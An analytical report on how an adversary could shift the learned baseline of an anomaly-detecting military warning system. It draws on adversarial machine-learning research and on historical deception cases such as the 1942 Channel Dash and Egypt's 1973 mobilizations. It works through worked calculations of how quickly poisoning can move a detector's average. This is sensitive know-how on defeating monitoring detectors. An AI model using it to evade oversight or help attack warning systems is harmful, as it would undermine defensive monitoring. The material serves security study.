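# How adversaries could shape the peacetime baselines of anomaly-detecting warning systems

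## What is a peacetime baseline, and how could an adversary shape it?

A warning system consists of the sensors, computers and people a state relies on to learn of an attack in time to respond. Some warning systems look for known signs of attack, such as the heat of a rocket engine. Others look for departures from a baseline, which is a record or model of normal activity. A state builds a baseline for a rival's armed forces by watching them in peacetime and recording, for example, how many transport aircraft fly on a given day, how often missile launchers leave their garrisons, and which radars transmit and when.

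The rival produces much of the data behind the baseline and can choose how to behave while others watch. Baseline shaping means behaving in peacetime so that an opponent's detector comes to treat attack preparations as normal. Conditioning is the older military term for repeating an activity until human watchers stop reacting to it. The rival can also provoke false alarms until the detector's operators respond slowly or make it less sensitive. Public evidence about either tactic in nuclear warning is thin, so this report draws much of its argument from computer security, where researchers have studied attacks on machine-learning programs for two decades.

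### A detector in miniature

Suppose an analyst counts how many missile launchers leave one base each week. Over ten weeks the counts are 4, 6, 5, 7, 3, 5, 6, 4, 5 and 5. Their average, 5, is the baseline. The analyst then sets a threshold of 4, so any count more than 4 away from the baseline raises an alert. A week with 12 departures would raise an alert, but a week with 8 would not. A program that does this is an anomaly detector, and it has no information about what launchers are for or why they left.

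The same idea extends to many measurements at once. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, write the average and the test as

$$\mathbf{c} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_1 + \mathbf{x}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{x}_n}{n}, \qquad \text{alert when } \|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}\| > \theta.$$

Each $\mathbf{x}_i$ is one past observation, recorded as a list of measurements, $\mathbf{c}$ is the average of these observations, $\mathbf{x}$ is the new observation, $\theta$ is the threshold, and the double bars denote the distance between the new observation and the average. Suppose the analyst also counts radio sessions at the base, which average 20 a week. A new week has 8 departures, 3 above average, and 24 sessions, 4 above average. Neither alone would exceed the threshold of 4, but the combined distance, $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, exceeds it. A real detector would first have to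 put departures and radio sessions on a common scale. Engineers have used this simple method for network intrusion detection, wireless sensor networks and jet-engine vibration data. It is not publicly known whether any military warning system uses it, but it illustrates the basic parts that more elaborate detectors share.

A detector can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real attack or preparation that raises no alert. A false alarm is an alert when nobody is preparing or carrying out an attack. Moving the threshold trades one for the other. Imagine that the launcher detector runs through 100 ordinary weeks and 10 weeks in which the base really is preparing for war, with these invented results:

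| Threshold | False alarms in 100 ordinary weeks | Misses in 10 weeks of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 |

As long as the busiest ordinary weeks resemble the quietest weeks of preparation, no threshold can eliminate both false alarms and missed preparations. Ordinary weeks also far outnumber weeks of preparation, so almost every alert will be false even when the detector works as designed. Twenty years contain about 1,040 weeks, so a false-alarm rate of 3 percent produces about 31 false alarms over a period that may include one real preparation or none. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies the need for very low rates of both errors as a particular difficulty of anomaly detection.

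This trade-off is documented in military practice. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 missile-warning instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The command may since have replaced it. According to the instruction, the relation between carrying out the warning mission and producing anomalous reports can be adjusted, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional theater chose speed and accepted more false reports, an approach called "assured" warning. For an attack on the United States itself, the instruction requires unambiguous reports.

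Requiring sensors to agree has much the same effect as raising a threshold. If two independent sensors each have a 90 percent chance of catching an event, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one catches it, but only an 81 percent chance that both do. Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley, then at the US National Defense University, describe this drop in detection in War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018). Their example is the satellite system that detects nuclear explosions, where insiders call the problem "the silent sensor syndrome".

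### Recognizing a launch and judging what is unusual

Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun, for example that missiles are in the air. Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that a state is preparing an attack. Writing about the early Minuteman missile force, the National Security Archive (2019) gives the dispersal of nuclear forces and other alerting activity as examples of strategic warning, and notes that detecting and properly interpreting such signs is a separate problem. Other sources define strategic warning more broadly. Under the 2011 instruction, it can come anywhere from minutes to days or longer before hostilities, and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) includes launch detection under the term. The narrower definition is more useful here because the two kinds of warning rest on different evidence.

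Tactical warning relies largely on recognizing physical signatures. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket plume, and engineers calibrate ground radars to the returns from ballistic missiles. An automatic alert follows when the data exceed preset limits. In the United States, according to Saltini and colleagues, at least two independent sensor systems must also have detected the threat. The 2011 instruction, as Hayes quotes it, likewise defines detection as identifying an event against background noise such as aurora and solar glare, and attributes the best performance to recognizing the event's characteristics. The launching state's past behavior has little effect on detection, because repeated test launches do not make later plumes any cooler. Past behavior can have more influence in the next step, when operators judge from a launch's direction and location whether it threatens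 anyone.

Strategic warning has no comparable signature to recognize. Launchers leave garrison before an attack, but they also leave for training. In most years, aircraft disperse, radio traffic rises, and ships sail without a war. An analyst or a program can only judge whether this month's activity is unusual compared with what the same forces did before. Baseline shaping mainly threatens strategic warning because the adversary's own past conduct is the standard for comparison. This is an inference from how the two kinds of warning work, and no military source cited here tests it.

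It is uncertain how far states have handed this judgment to learned detectors. Saltini and colleagues write that current AI could separate normal activity from threats by analyzing data over time, and they expect warning systems to use it to detect changes in an adversary's behavior. They also report that in 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of Strategic Command, called AI central to modernizing nuclear command and control but insisted that humans keep the final decision. They conclude from such signs that integration is probably under way, but this is a reasoned guess because much of the subject is classified.

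### How the watched state adds to the record

An average computed once would soon become outdated. If the launcher base receives a second unit and its normal week rises from 5 departures to 10, a detector with the old baseline and a threshold of 4 raises an alert every week from then on. A frozen reference, meaning a baseline fixed at a chosen date and not updated automatically, has this drawback by design. Operators therefore retrain the detector on newer data. Kloft and Laskov observe that most applications of anomaly detection face data that change over time (network traffic varies with the hour of the day), and that in the extreme case the program updates its average after every new observation. The span of past data it uses is the retraining window. With a ten-week window, each new week replaces the oldest one. If a week with 8 departures replaces a week with 4, a baseline of 5 rises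 to 5.4.

The detector calculates the same baseline whether the base has grown or its commander has ordered extra departures for show. An adversary could therefore shift the baseline without breaking into a computer. Kloft and Laskov distinguish "write" permission, the power to alter stored training data, from "append" permission, the power to add to it by sending new data. Their attacker has only append permission. A state under observation has it too, since every exercise that a satellite photographs and every radar transmission that a receiver records becomes another data point. Extending their distinction to a military system is again an inference, though a small one. It holds wherever the detector retrains on what it observes and nobody screens the observations first.

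Peacetime data also come with a kind of label. If forces mobilize and no attack follows, the mobilization would naturally be recorded, correctly, as "normal". A related problem in computer security is clean-label poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues define as poisoning in which the attacker cannot control the labels on the training examples. Checking the labels more carefully would do little against a real exercise, because its label is already correct.

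The watched state has some advantages over a hacker and some disadvantages. It may generate nearly all the observations of its own forces, whereas someone attacking a network usually contributes a fraction of the traffic. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, find it hard to see how a program could learn anything useful if an attacker had arbitrary control over all its training data, although they discuss strategies that would still make the attacker's task harder. A military's control over its own conduct is much more limited, because it has to train crews, maintain equipment and pay for fuel. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector exactly, reasoning that someone who can listen to the same traffic can reconstruct the model. A state knows its own past behavior better than any observer does, but it may not know which parts of that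 behavior the opponent's sensors caught, which measurements the detector uses, or how long the window is.

### The two tactics among attacks on learning systems

Barreno and colleagues sort attacks along three lines. A causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the finished detector. An integrity attack aims at misses, and an availability attack usually works through false alarms. Finally, an attack may target one particular input or cause failures over a broad class of them. Vassilev and colleagues keep the division between training and deployment and the one between integrity and availability, although their "availability" covers any disruption of timely and reliable service. Carried over to a warning system, the first two lines give four cases:

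| | Aims at misses | Aims at false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Baseline shaping: repeated exercises make preparations look normal | A deliberately quiet spell lowers the baseline, and ordinary activity later raises alerts |
| After deployment | Preparations stay below a threshold that the adversary knows | Provoked alarms wear down the people and thresholds behind the detector |

Baseline shaping is thus a causative integrity attack, a form of poisoning, which means influencing what a model learns through its training data. It would normally be targeted too, since the adversary needs the detector to miss one particular plan. The closest civilian parallel in Barreno and colleagues is a hypothetical spammer who sends harmless messages containing the words of a future advertisement in a different order. A filter that looks only at individual words learns to pass these messages,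 and so later passes the advertisement. The spammer's main difficulty is timing, because the filter must retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign begins. An exercise meant to shape a baseline would likewise be wasted if it were held after the detector's last retraining before the adversary acts.

Provoked false alarms belong with the exploratory availability attacks. Kloft and Laskov give the example of sending junk data to trigger alarms, which they call a "red herring" attack. That name is best avoided because Barreno and colleagues use it for a different attack, which works through training and causes misses. Provoked false alarms fit their category less closely than baseline shaping fits its own. A vandal who floods a filter may want only disruption, but an adversary planning an attack wants operators to miss it because the false alarms have led them to switch the detector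 off, raise its threshold or stop believing it. Provoked alarms can also become a form of poisoning if analysts record each one as harmless and the detector retrains on those records.

Barreno and colleagues found few exploratory availability attacks on the learning parts of systems, and suspected that an attacker who wants to cause disruption has easier ways to do it. They were writing about computer networks in 2010, and their judgment may not apply well to a warning system that the adversary can reach only by acting in front of its sensors.

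### Early statements of the concern

Jacob Simpson described baseline shaping in an October 2020 article for The Forge, a site of Australia's Department of Defence. The article gives his own views and advises Australian forces on how to defeat a "sensing grid", a planned network that would fuse all sources of intelligence into one picture for conventional operations and let software predict an opponent's next move. The software would group observations by features such as the number of flights, ship movements and radar signals, and flag whatever fell outside the normal groups.

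One of his proposals would not affect the detector's training. If Australia learned that an opponent treated a sudden rise in daily air mobility flights as a sign of attack, it could keep its flights below the level that triggers the warning. Another proposal amounts to baseline shaping. Against a system that learns continuously from live data, he suggested creating "false patterns of life", or lowering the system's sensitivity to chosen features, until it classified abnormal behavior as normal. He saw this as long-term preparation for critical operations. His evidence came from computer networks, where intruders increase their presence slowly enough that the security software learns to classify it as normal. He cited no military case, and the proposal depends on the opponent letting its detector learn from live observations with little human checking.

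Nuño and Standley raised the concern about false alarms earlier, in a 2018 War on the Rocks article. Discussing a surprise nuclear strike, they warned that operators would hesitate to declare an emergency after experiencing false alarms "unknowingly contrived by the enemy". They make this claim in one sentence of a longer argument about training and procurement, and give no example. The claim is about human operators, not learned detectors, and it concerns tactical warning. Baseline shaping mostly does not affect tactical warning, because repetition cannot change a rocket's heat signature, but repeated false alarms might make a watch officer less willing to believe a report of a launch.

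None of these works documents a case of baseline shaping against a learned nuclear warning system. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because much of nuclear warning is secret. A successful attempt would also be hard to notice from outside, since it would look like a run of routine exercises that raised no alert.

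## Has gradual conditioning worked against human watchers?

Armed forces tried to lull each other's watchers long before computers did any monitoring. *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a study sponsored by a research program at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) around 1980, compared rules of thumb about military deception with historical cases. A US Army field manual on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the study's maxim on conditioning in nearly the same words. It says that the targets of a deception often fail to detect small changes in indicators, the observable signs of what an opponent is doing, "even if the cumulative change over time is large". At the imaginary launcher base, a watcher who compares each week only with the week before might accept 5 departures, then 6, then 7, and eventually 12, although a jump from 5 to 12 would have caused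 alarm.

The study's statistical evidence concerns a different maxim, about exploiting what the target already believes. It comes from a collection of twentieth-century military operations that the deception researcher Barton Whaley began. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, summarizes Whaley's original analysis of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases in which someone attempted it, and 79 percent of the cases exploited something the target already believed. The Army manual likewise states that surprise is more likely when a deception builds on the enemy's preconceptions. None of these findings measures whether people miss slow change. For that, the study gives illustrations, the main one being the escape of three German warships through the English Channel in 1942.

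### Why watchers may fail to add up small changes

Richards Heuer, then at the US Naval Postgraduate School, argued instead that analysts may notice every change and still fail to see what the changes add up to. They form a view early, when the evidence is poor, and are then slow to correct it. Later reports arrive a few at a time. No single report is enough to overturn the view, so analysts interpret each one to fit it and never examine all the reports together. Once analysts have put a judgment in writing, they and their organization have a stake in defending it. Heuer also cites anchoring, the tendency to start from an existing estimate and adjust it too little.

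His example comes from the US intelligence community's review of its own work before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The review was still classified when he wrote. Analysts said they had worked from each day's reports and hastily compared them with the previous day's. This is very close to what the launcher watcher does by looking back only one week.

Watch officers, whose job is to look for signs of attack, pose a different problem for a deceiver. Heuer expected them to overestimate the chance of an attack because they had trained for it and rehearsed it, which makes them hard to persuade that nothing is happening. He suggested that an adversary might instead provoke several alerts with no attack planned, so that the memory of recent false alarms competes with the rehearsed attack. This is conditioning through large, obvious events, and it does not depend on anyone overlooking a small change.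 (Experiments on alarm fatigue test a similar effect in other occupations.)

Most of Heuer's evidence comes from psychology laboratories. He discussed the findings with experienced intelligence analysts in training courses, and they broadly agreed that the same processes affect their work. He also repeated several of the experiments with them, but only as small, informal classroom demonstrations. He warned that it is hard to show that a bias was the main cause of any particular historical mistake.

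### The Channel Dash, February 1942

On the night of 11 February 1942 the German battle cruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, in western France. They sailed up the English Channel, passed Dover in daylight and reached German waters. The popular explanation is that the Germans had accustomed British radar operators to jamming by increasing it slowly. Three accounts agree on this method but differ on how long it took. In the RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022), the jamming starts at low power in early February and grows gradually, to disguise its source. In the Canadian War Museum's *Electronic Warfare*, the increase takes three days. The CIA study describes a few minutes of interference each dawn in January, lengthening day by day.

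German planning records point to a sudden start to the jamming. On 5 February the naval command in the west told the Luftwaffe that the British immediately recognized any jamming. It feared that jamming from daybreak would only alert them. It wanted the jamming to begin abruptly when the ships were off Fécamp, on the Normandy coast, unless the British spotted them sooner. The next day the Luftwaffe agreed to this plan for the Dover Straits. In its report of 29 April, the naval command described the operation as the first use of jamming transmitters against the British radars that searched for ships, and credited the transmitters with hiding the squadron for about two and a half hours within radar range.

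The British had nevertheless grown used to some interference. According to *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of Britain's official naval history published on ibiblio, the jamming on 12 February began at about 9:20 a.m. Similar jamming had come and gone for some weeks, so nobody attached much importance to it until it became continuous an hour later. Radar also showed German aircraft north of Le Havre from 8:25, but operators discounted them because they saw such aircraft so often. This is a documented case of habituation in a military warning system, but not of baseline shaping, because the earlier interference may have had other purposes and the German plan was to surprise the operators.

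British specialists were not greatly impressed by the jamming itself. The minutes of an Air Ministry meeting on 23 February record that it lasted from 9:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. and affected every type of radar station to some degree, except those working on wavelengths of 10 and 50 centimeters. Those present judged it better than earlier jamming but not "a very good attempt". Britain's radar research establishment thought transmitters in aircraft would have worked better, unaware that two German bombers had carried some that morning. In July the RAF's scientific intelligence branch rated the operation more highly, calling it the first time jamming had been both sustained and powerful.

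One of the new 10-centimeter radar sets, on the cliffs above Dover, tracked the squadron clearly despite the jamming. According to the RAF, it showed plots moving northeast at 25 knots, which the British at first took for air-sea rescue aircraft. Squadron Leader Bill Igoe came on duty later in the morning and realized from the same radar data that the plots were moving too fast for a merchant convoy and far too slowly for aircraft. He knew that the German ships might leave Brest any day, and raised the alarm.

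The ships sailed at 10:45 p.m., more than ten hours before the jamming began, and several failures had helped them by then. The British had radar-equipped aircraft patrolling three lines to detect them. The ships were within range of the first for only a few minutes, and its crew detected nothing. The aircraft on the second went home when its radar broke down, and nobody sent a replacement or told the admiral at Dover. The ships never came within range of the third. Two Spitfires flew over the squadron at 10:42 a.m., but the pilots reported it only after landing at 11:09. Familiarity with jamming accounts for about one of the more than twelve hours between the ships' sailing and the pilots' report.

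The Admiralty had also warned its commanders on 2 February that the ships would most probably come up the Channel, although the admiral at Dover expected them at or before daylight. In March 1942 Clement Attlee told the House of Commons that a board of inquiry had found no serious deficiencies in foresight, cooperation or organization, apart from a few points (Hansard, 1942). The government kept the board's report secret, and Attlee's wartime reassurance is weaker evidence than the detailed record of failed patrols and late reports.

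### Egypt's mobilizations before October 1973

Egypt in 1973 is a better example of conditioning, because the Egyptians repeated the preparations they would need for war. During 1973 the Egyptian army held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal, and called up and released reservists about twenty times. It announced another exercise for the start of October and let it be known that the reservists would soon go home. On 6 October it crossed the canal, while Syria attacked the Golan Heights. Israeli military intelligence had explained the Egyptian activity as an exercise and had rated the probability of war as low until the eve of the attack.

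In April and May 1973, Egyptian preparations and reports from secret sources had also suggested that war was near. David Elazar, the chief of staff, placed the army on a heightened alert called Blue-White, which included calling up some reservists and speeding up the formation of new units. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had thought war unlikely. No war came that spring, which made Zeira's judgment seem sound despite Elazar's costly precautions. In October Zeira again advised that war was unlikely, and Israel did not order a general call-up of its reserves until the morning of the attack.

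Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, wrote in his memoirs that he had staged the spring scare. He also said that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli defense minister, had blamed his failure to take the third threat seriously on two earlier mobilizations, which cost ten million dollars each. Sadat had good reason to present a successful surprise as long planned. Historians still disagree about whether he intended to attack in May and then postponed.

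Repetition could have made the Israelis less alarmed by mobilizations even if they were unbiased. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one month in 100 ends in an attack and that Egypt always mobilizes beforehand. If Egypt also mobilizes in one peaceful month in 10, a mobilization raises the probability of attack from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If it mobilizes in every second peaceful month, a mobilization raises the probability to only about 2 percent. A watcher who becomes less alarmed may therefore be reasoning correctly, because repetition has made a mobilization weaker evidence of war.

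Even so, an older belief may explain much of Israel's surprise. According to Heuer, Israeli officials believed that the Arab states would not attack without the airpower to control the skies. Zeira already relied on such reasoning in the spring, before anyone could have learned from Blue-White to distrust alarms. The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, likewise gave great weight to intelligence officers' attachment to their assumptions about Egypt. American analysts also failed to expect the war, although the United States had not paid for any of the mobilizations, so the cost of false alarms cannot be the whole explanation. However, the American error was not fully independent of the Israeli one, because the United States gave weight to Israeli assessments.

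### Exercises as cover in 1968

An exercise can hide preparations even if the watchers have never grown tired of exercises. Before the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968, they spent the summer moving troops around it. In a retrospective on the crisis, the CIA (2009) lists three exercises and describes them as designed to mask the build-up:

| Exercise | Dates in 1968 | Activity |
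|---|---|---|
| Šumava | 20–30 June | Command posts and communications, with Soviet, East German, Polish and Czechoslovak troops inside Czechoslovakia |
| Niemen | 23 July–10 August | Supply and transport services, with reservists recalled and civilian vehicles requisitioned |
| Skyshield | 11–20 August | Air defense |

The exercises differed in kind, so they gave watchers little chance to get used to any one activity. The second alarmed analysts most, because it recalled reservists and took over civilian trucks, which an army can use to move an invasion force. In early August a CIA research office reported that the Soviet high command appeared to have prepared enough to intervene if political leaders wished. Radio Prague's *CIA clearly warned of Warsaw Pact invasion in 1968* dates the warning to 2 August.

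Most American analysts still expected restraint, largely for political reasons. Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders held talks at the end of July, and a summit of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, then issued a mild statement of solidarity. Soviet leaders then left for their August holidays. According to the CIA, they decided to invade only on 18 August, so even a perfect count of troops before then could not have revealed the decision. Analysts also lacked recent satellite photographs, because the film from the satellite then in orbit did not come back until after the invasion.

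On 20 August Richard Helms, the CIA director, told President Lyndon Johnson that an emergency meeting of the Soviet leadership probably meant invasion. Johnson disagreed because he assumed the meeting was about arms-control talks that the two governments were about to announce, which Helms did not know about. This innocent explanation misled Johnson, and the summer's exercises had little to do with his mistake.

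The CIA concluded that it had given ample strategic warning and never withdrawn it, but it was judging its own performance. An excerpt from a history by the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, partly supports the claim. Walt Rostow, the national security advisor, and David McManis, deputy chief of the White House Situation Room, were convinced that an invasion was imminent but felt they could not predict the date. The exercises may have helped to hide the timing, but they did not convince the two men that the troops were harmless.

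### Russia's build-ups of 2021 and 2022

In March and April 2021 Russia moved about 100,000 troops toward Ukraine. Sergei Shoigu, the defense minister, then described the deployment as an exercise and ordered the troops home, although some units left heavy equipment near the border. Russia held its large Zapad exercise in September and began another build-up in the autumn. In February 2022 its forces entered Belarus for an exercise that was due to end on the 20th, but they stayed after that date. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine began on 24 February.

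The United States and Britain had warned for months that Russia was preparing to invade, but other governments doubted it until very late. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the attack began. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defense staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French analysts had expected conquering Ukraine to take such a heavy toll on Russia that it would choose another option. Oleksii Reznikov, Ukraine's defense minister, came closest to the reasoning that conditioning is supposed to produce when he told parliament in late January that Russian military activity did not differ significantly from that of the previous spring.

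All of these governments had watched the spring 2021 build-up end without an invasion. If repetition were enough to lull a watcher, it should have lulled American and British officials too. They had intelligence on Russian plans as well as troop movements, including evidence that an ordinary exercise would not produce. They shared some of this intelligence with allies, who often read it differently. Burkhard's explanation was about cost, not earlier build-ups. Reznikov may have sincerely believed his comparison, but the Ukrainian government was also trying to prevent panic and protect the economy, so his public words are uncertain evidence of what he believed.

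The French argument was partly right, because the war proved extremely costly and Russia failed to take Kyiv. But the French were wrong to infer that Russian leaders would foresee those costs and hold back.

### Assumptions, repetition and the choice of cases

In 1968, 1973 and 2022, the watchers who were wrong had a theory of what the opponent would consider worthwhile. In a study that Heuer discusses, Abraham Ben-Zvi found the same pattern in five surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, China's intervention in Korea, China's attack on India in 1962, and the 1973 war. In each case, officials discounted specific signs of attack because the signs conflicted with longer-standing assumptions. This kind of surprise does not require a series of exercises. Japan, for example, had not rehearsed its attack within sight of Hawaii.

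Repetition can also work by reinforcing assumptions. Heuer argued that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing the target's mind. A run of harmless exercises gives someone who already expects peace a ready explanation for the next one. It may have much less effect on someone who expects war, as the British and American warnings in 2022 suggest. This is an inference from a few cases, but it fits them better than the claim that people simply stop noticing frequent events.

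Researchers' choice of cases makes conditioning look more reliable than it may be. Historians study exercises that turned into invasions and have little reason to write about the many that ended without an attack. Heuer raised a similar objection to Ben-Zvi, who had not considered cases in which analysts rightly dismissed alarming signs as maneuvers or bluff. Whaley's success rate of 91 percent has a related weakness, because deceptions that their targets ignored may leave no trace in the archives. Familiar exercises also do not always reassure watchers. Able Archer 83, one of a series of annual NATO command exercises, seems to have worried some Soviet officials.

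Watchers who have been fooled can also become too suspicious. In November 1977, four years after the surprise attack, Sadat announced that he would visit Jerusalem. Heuer recounts that Israeli military intelligence thought the offer was most likely a deception to hide preparations for an Egyptian attack. Sadat did visit, and a peace treaty followed.

A fair test would cover every major build-up between a pair of rivals, including those that led to nothing. It would compare how watchers judged the first and the tenth, accounting for what they already believed and what other intelligence they had. Judging by Heuer's description of their work, neither Whaley nor Ben-Zvi made that comparison.

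## How can repeated activity move a learned detector's idea of normal?

The effect of repeated activity is easier to study in a program than in people. Anyone who knows a program's update rule can calculate how it will treat the tenth build-up after recording the first nine, whereas nobody can test how Israeli analysts would have judged Egypt's October 1973 mobilization without the earlier ones. Kloft and Laskov made this calculation for the simple averaging detector described earlier. They proved theorems about the program and tested them on web traffic. No military source cited here applies the theorems to armed forces, so doing so is an inference.

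An imaginary missile base illustrates the theorems. In a normal week, 20 of its launchers are out of garrison. The detector starts with 52 such weeks in memory, so its average is 20. Its threshold, $r$, is 10, so at first it raises an alert in any week with more than 30 or fewer than 10 launchers out. Attack preparations would put 60 launchers in the field, and the detector will let 60 pass only if the average has risen to at least 50.

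Kloft and Laskov measure such a shift by the relative displacement $D$, which is the distance the average has moved toward the attack in units of $r$. For a single count it is

$$D_i = \frac{c_i - c_0}{r},$$

where $c_0$ is the average at the start and $c_i$ is the average after the adversary has added $i$ observations. Moving the average from 20 to 50 means a displacement of $(50-20)/10 = 3$.

### The largest step without an alert

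In the model, the detector updates its average after every observation it does not flag. If the base sent out all 60 launchers in the first week, the detector would raise an alert and leave its average unchanged. Sending out 30, the highest count that raises no alert, would move the average twice as far as sending out 25. As the average rises, so does the number of launchers the base can send out without an alert, so it can send out slightly more the following week.

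Kloft and Laskov prove that the adversary's best strategy is to place each new observation exactly $r$ from the current average, on the straight line toward the attack. With a single count, the line points upward. If the detector also counted radio sessions, the base would have to raise launchers and sessions together, in the proportions that attack preparations would produce.

### A detector that keeps everything

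Start with 52 weeks at 20 launchers and add one week at 30. The average of the 53 weeks is 20.19, a rise of 10/53. The next permitted count is 30.19, and adding it raises the average by 10/54. The rise after that is 10/55. Dividing each rise by $r = 10$ gives 1/53, 1/54, 1/55 and so on, so after $i$ weeks

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n+2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n+i} \;\le\; \ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right),$$

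where $n$ is the number of observations at the start, here 52. The logarithm comes from comparing the sum with the area under the curve $1/x$ between $n$ and $n+i$. Each fraction is slightly smaller than the matching strip of that area, and the whole area is $\ln(n+i) - \ln(n)$, which equals $\ln(1+i/n)$.

Solving for $i$ gives the adversary's minimum effort:

$$i \ge n\,(e^{D}-1) = 52 \times (e^{3}-1) \approx 992.$$

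The base would have to keep raising its activity for at least 992 weeks, or about 19 years. (The exact sum reaches 3 after about 1,002 weeks.) Raising the average from 20 to 30 launchers takes at least 89 weeks, raising it to 40 takes roughly another 243, and raising it to 50 takes roughly another 660. Kloft and Laskov credit the finding that effort grows exponentially to Nelson and Joseph, who analyzed full memory in 2006.

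The average rises more slowly over time because each new week counts for less in a longer record. The base's early exercises also eventually slow the rise. A week with 31 launchers helped to raise the average when it was 21, but the same week holds the average down once the base is trying to move it from 40 to 41.

### Why forgetting makes the average easier to move

A detector with full memory averages every week it has recorded, so new activity barely moves its baseline. This makes it secure but also impractical, because it adapts just as slowly to harmless changes. Suppose it has recorded 1,000 weeks with 20 launchers at a base, and the base then grows for ordinary reasons until 30 is normal. The average would take another 1,000 weeks to reach 25.

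The alternative is to fix the memory at $n$ observations. In the simplest version, each new week receives a weight of 1/52 and the existing average keeps the remaining 51/52:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c + \frac{x-c}{n}.$$

Here $x$ is the new week's count. Old observations never vanish completely under this rule, but they fade, and each loses half its influence in about 36 weeks. The base again chooses a count that is $r$ above the average, so $x - c = r$ and the average rises by $r/n$. That is 10/52 of a launcher per week, or about 0.19. The rise is as large in the hundredth week as in the first, because $n$ no longer grows. Adding up the steps gives

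$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i = nD = 52 \times 3 = 156 \text{ weeks}.$$

The displacement now takes three years instead of nineteen. A displacement of 3 takes three times the length of the detector's memory, so a detector with a ten-week memory would need only 30 weeks of the same treatment.

A rolling window, which drops the oldest week whenever a new one arrives, is even easier to move. Kloft and Laskov say the analysis is similar, because the adversary knows in advance which observation will disappear, but they give no separate formula. If the adversary applies the same strategy week by week at the imaginary base, the average reaches 50 after 89 weeks. It rises faster because the week that drops out is lower than the current average. When the average has reached 30, for example, a new week with 40 launchers replaces an old week with 20, so the average rises by 20/52, twice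 as much as under fading memory.

| Memory | Weeks to move the average to 30 (D = 1) | To 40 (D = 2) | To 50 (D = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window of 52 weeks | 37 | 62 | 89 |
| Fading memory, n = 52 | 52 | 104 | 156 |
| Full memory | at least 89 | at least 332 | at least 992 |

Retraining less often would slow the rolling window. If the detector recalculated its average only once a year, the base could hold its count at 30 for the first year, 40 for the second and 50 for the third. The detector would then accept 60, also after 156 weeks.

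Forgetting is dangerous mainly when attack preparations look very different from peacetime activity. For small displacements, full memory offers almost no extra protection. If preparations put only 32 launchers in the field, the average would have to rise by 2, a displacement of 0.2, which takes 11 weeks with fading memory and 12 with full memory.

Kloft and Laskov also tested replacing the stored observation most similar to each new one, which should keep the stored data varied. They simulated 100 stored points with between 2 and 100 measurements per point, and added 500 attack points. The average still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster when each point had more measurements. With many measurements, this rule was less secure than the simple fading average. Tracking more features of a missile force would therefore not, by itself, make its baseline harder to shift.

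They suggest a larger memory as a compromise, which slows the attack in proportion. With fading memory, doubling it to 104 weeks would mean the base needed 312 weeks instead of 156, but it would also slow the detector's response to real change. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports a similar delay in a neural-network detector with no adversary present. After the data changed, a detector trained on the latest 2,000 observations adapted more slowly than one trained on the latest 100, but ended up more accurate. A window of 1,000 was second most accurate and adapted considerably sooner than the window of 2,000. The designers chose a group of models with windows between 1,000 and 3,000. A choice that works well for natural change may still give an adversary enough time to move the average.

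A detector that discards flagged observations can adapt only to gradual change, which is the kind the adversary produces. If the base doubled in size overnight, the detector would flag every week until somebody reset it, just as one with a frozen reference would.

### The activity has to become normal

Activity at the base rises along with the average. The permitted count is 30 in the first week. With fading memory, it then rises by 0.19 a week, passing 40 after one year and 50 after two. In week 156 it is 59.8, almost the 60 launchers that the attack requires. By the time the detector would no longer flag the preparations, the base is already carrying out nearly all of the visible activity every week.

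This kind of baseline shaping cannot conceal a rare activity, because it works by making the activity common. By then the detector correctly classifies 60 launchers in the field as close to normal, and the count no longer helps an observer distinguish peace from preparation for war. Egypt's repeated mobilizations weakened the evidence in much the same way, except that Egypt could mobilize fully, stand down and mobilize again.

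The imaginary base has less freedom. Once the average has passed 30, a return to the old level of 20 would fall outside the threshold. The detector would alert its operators to such a quiet week and discard it, leaving the average unchanged. If the base returned to 20 for good, the operators would get an alert every week. To avoid these alerts, the base has to keep up the higher activity until it attacks, and its commander has to pay for it.

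If the detector also learned from flagged weeks, the base could take a cruder approach, closer to Egypt's, and send out all 60 launchers from the start. With a rolling window of 52 weeks, the average would reach 50 after 39 such weeks, and the 40th would pass without an alert. But each of the first 39 would raise one, so the plan would work only if the people receiving the alerts dismissed them.

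### When the adversary supplies only part of the data

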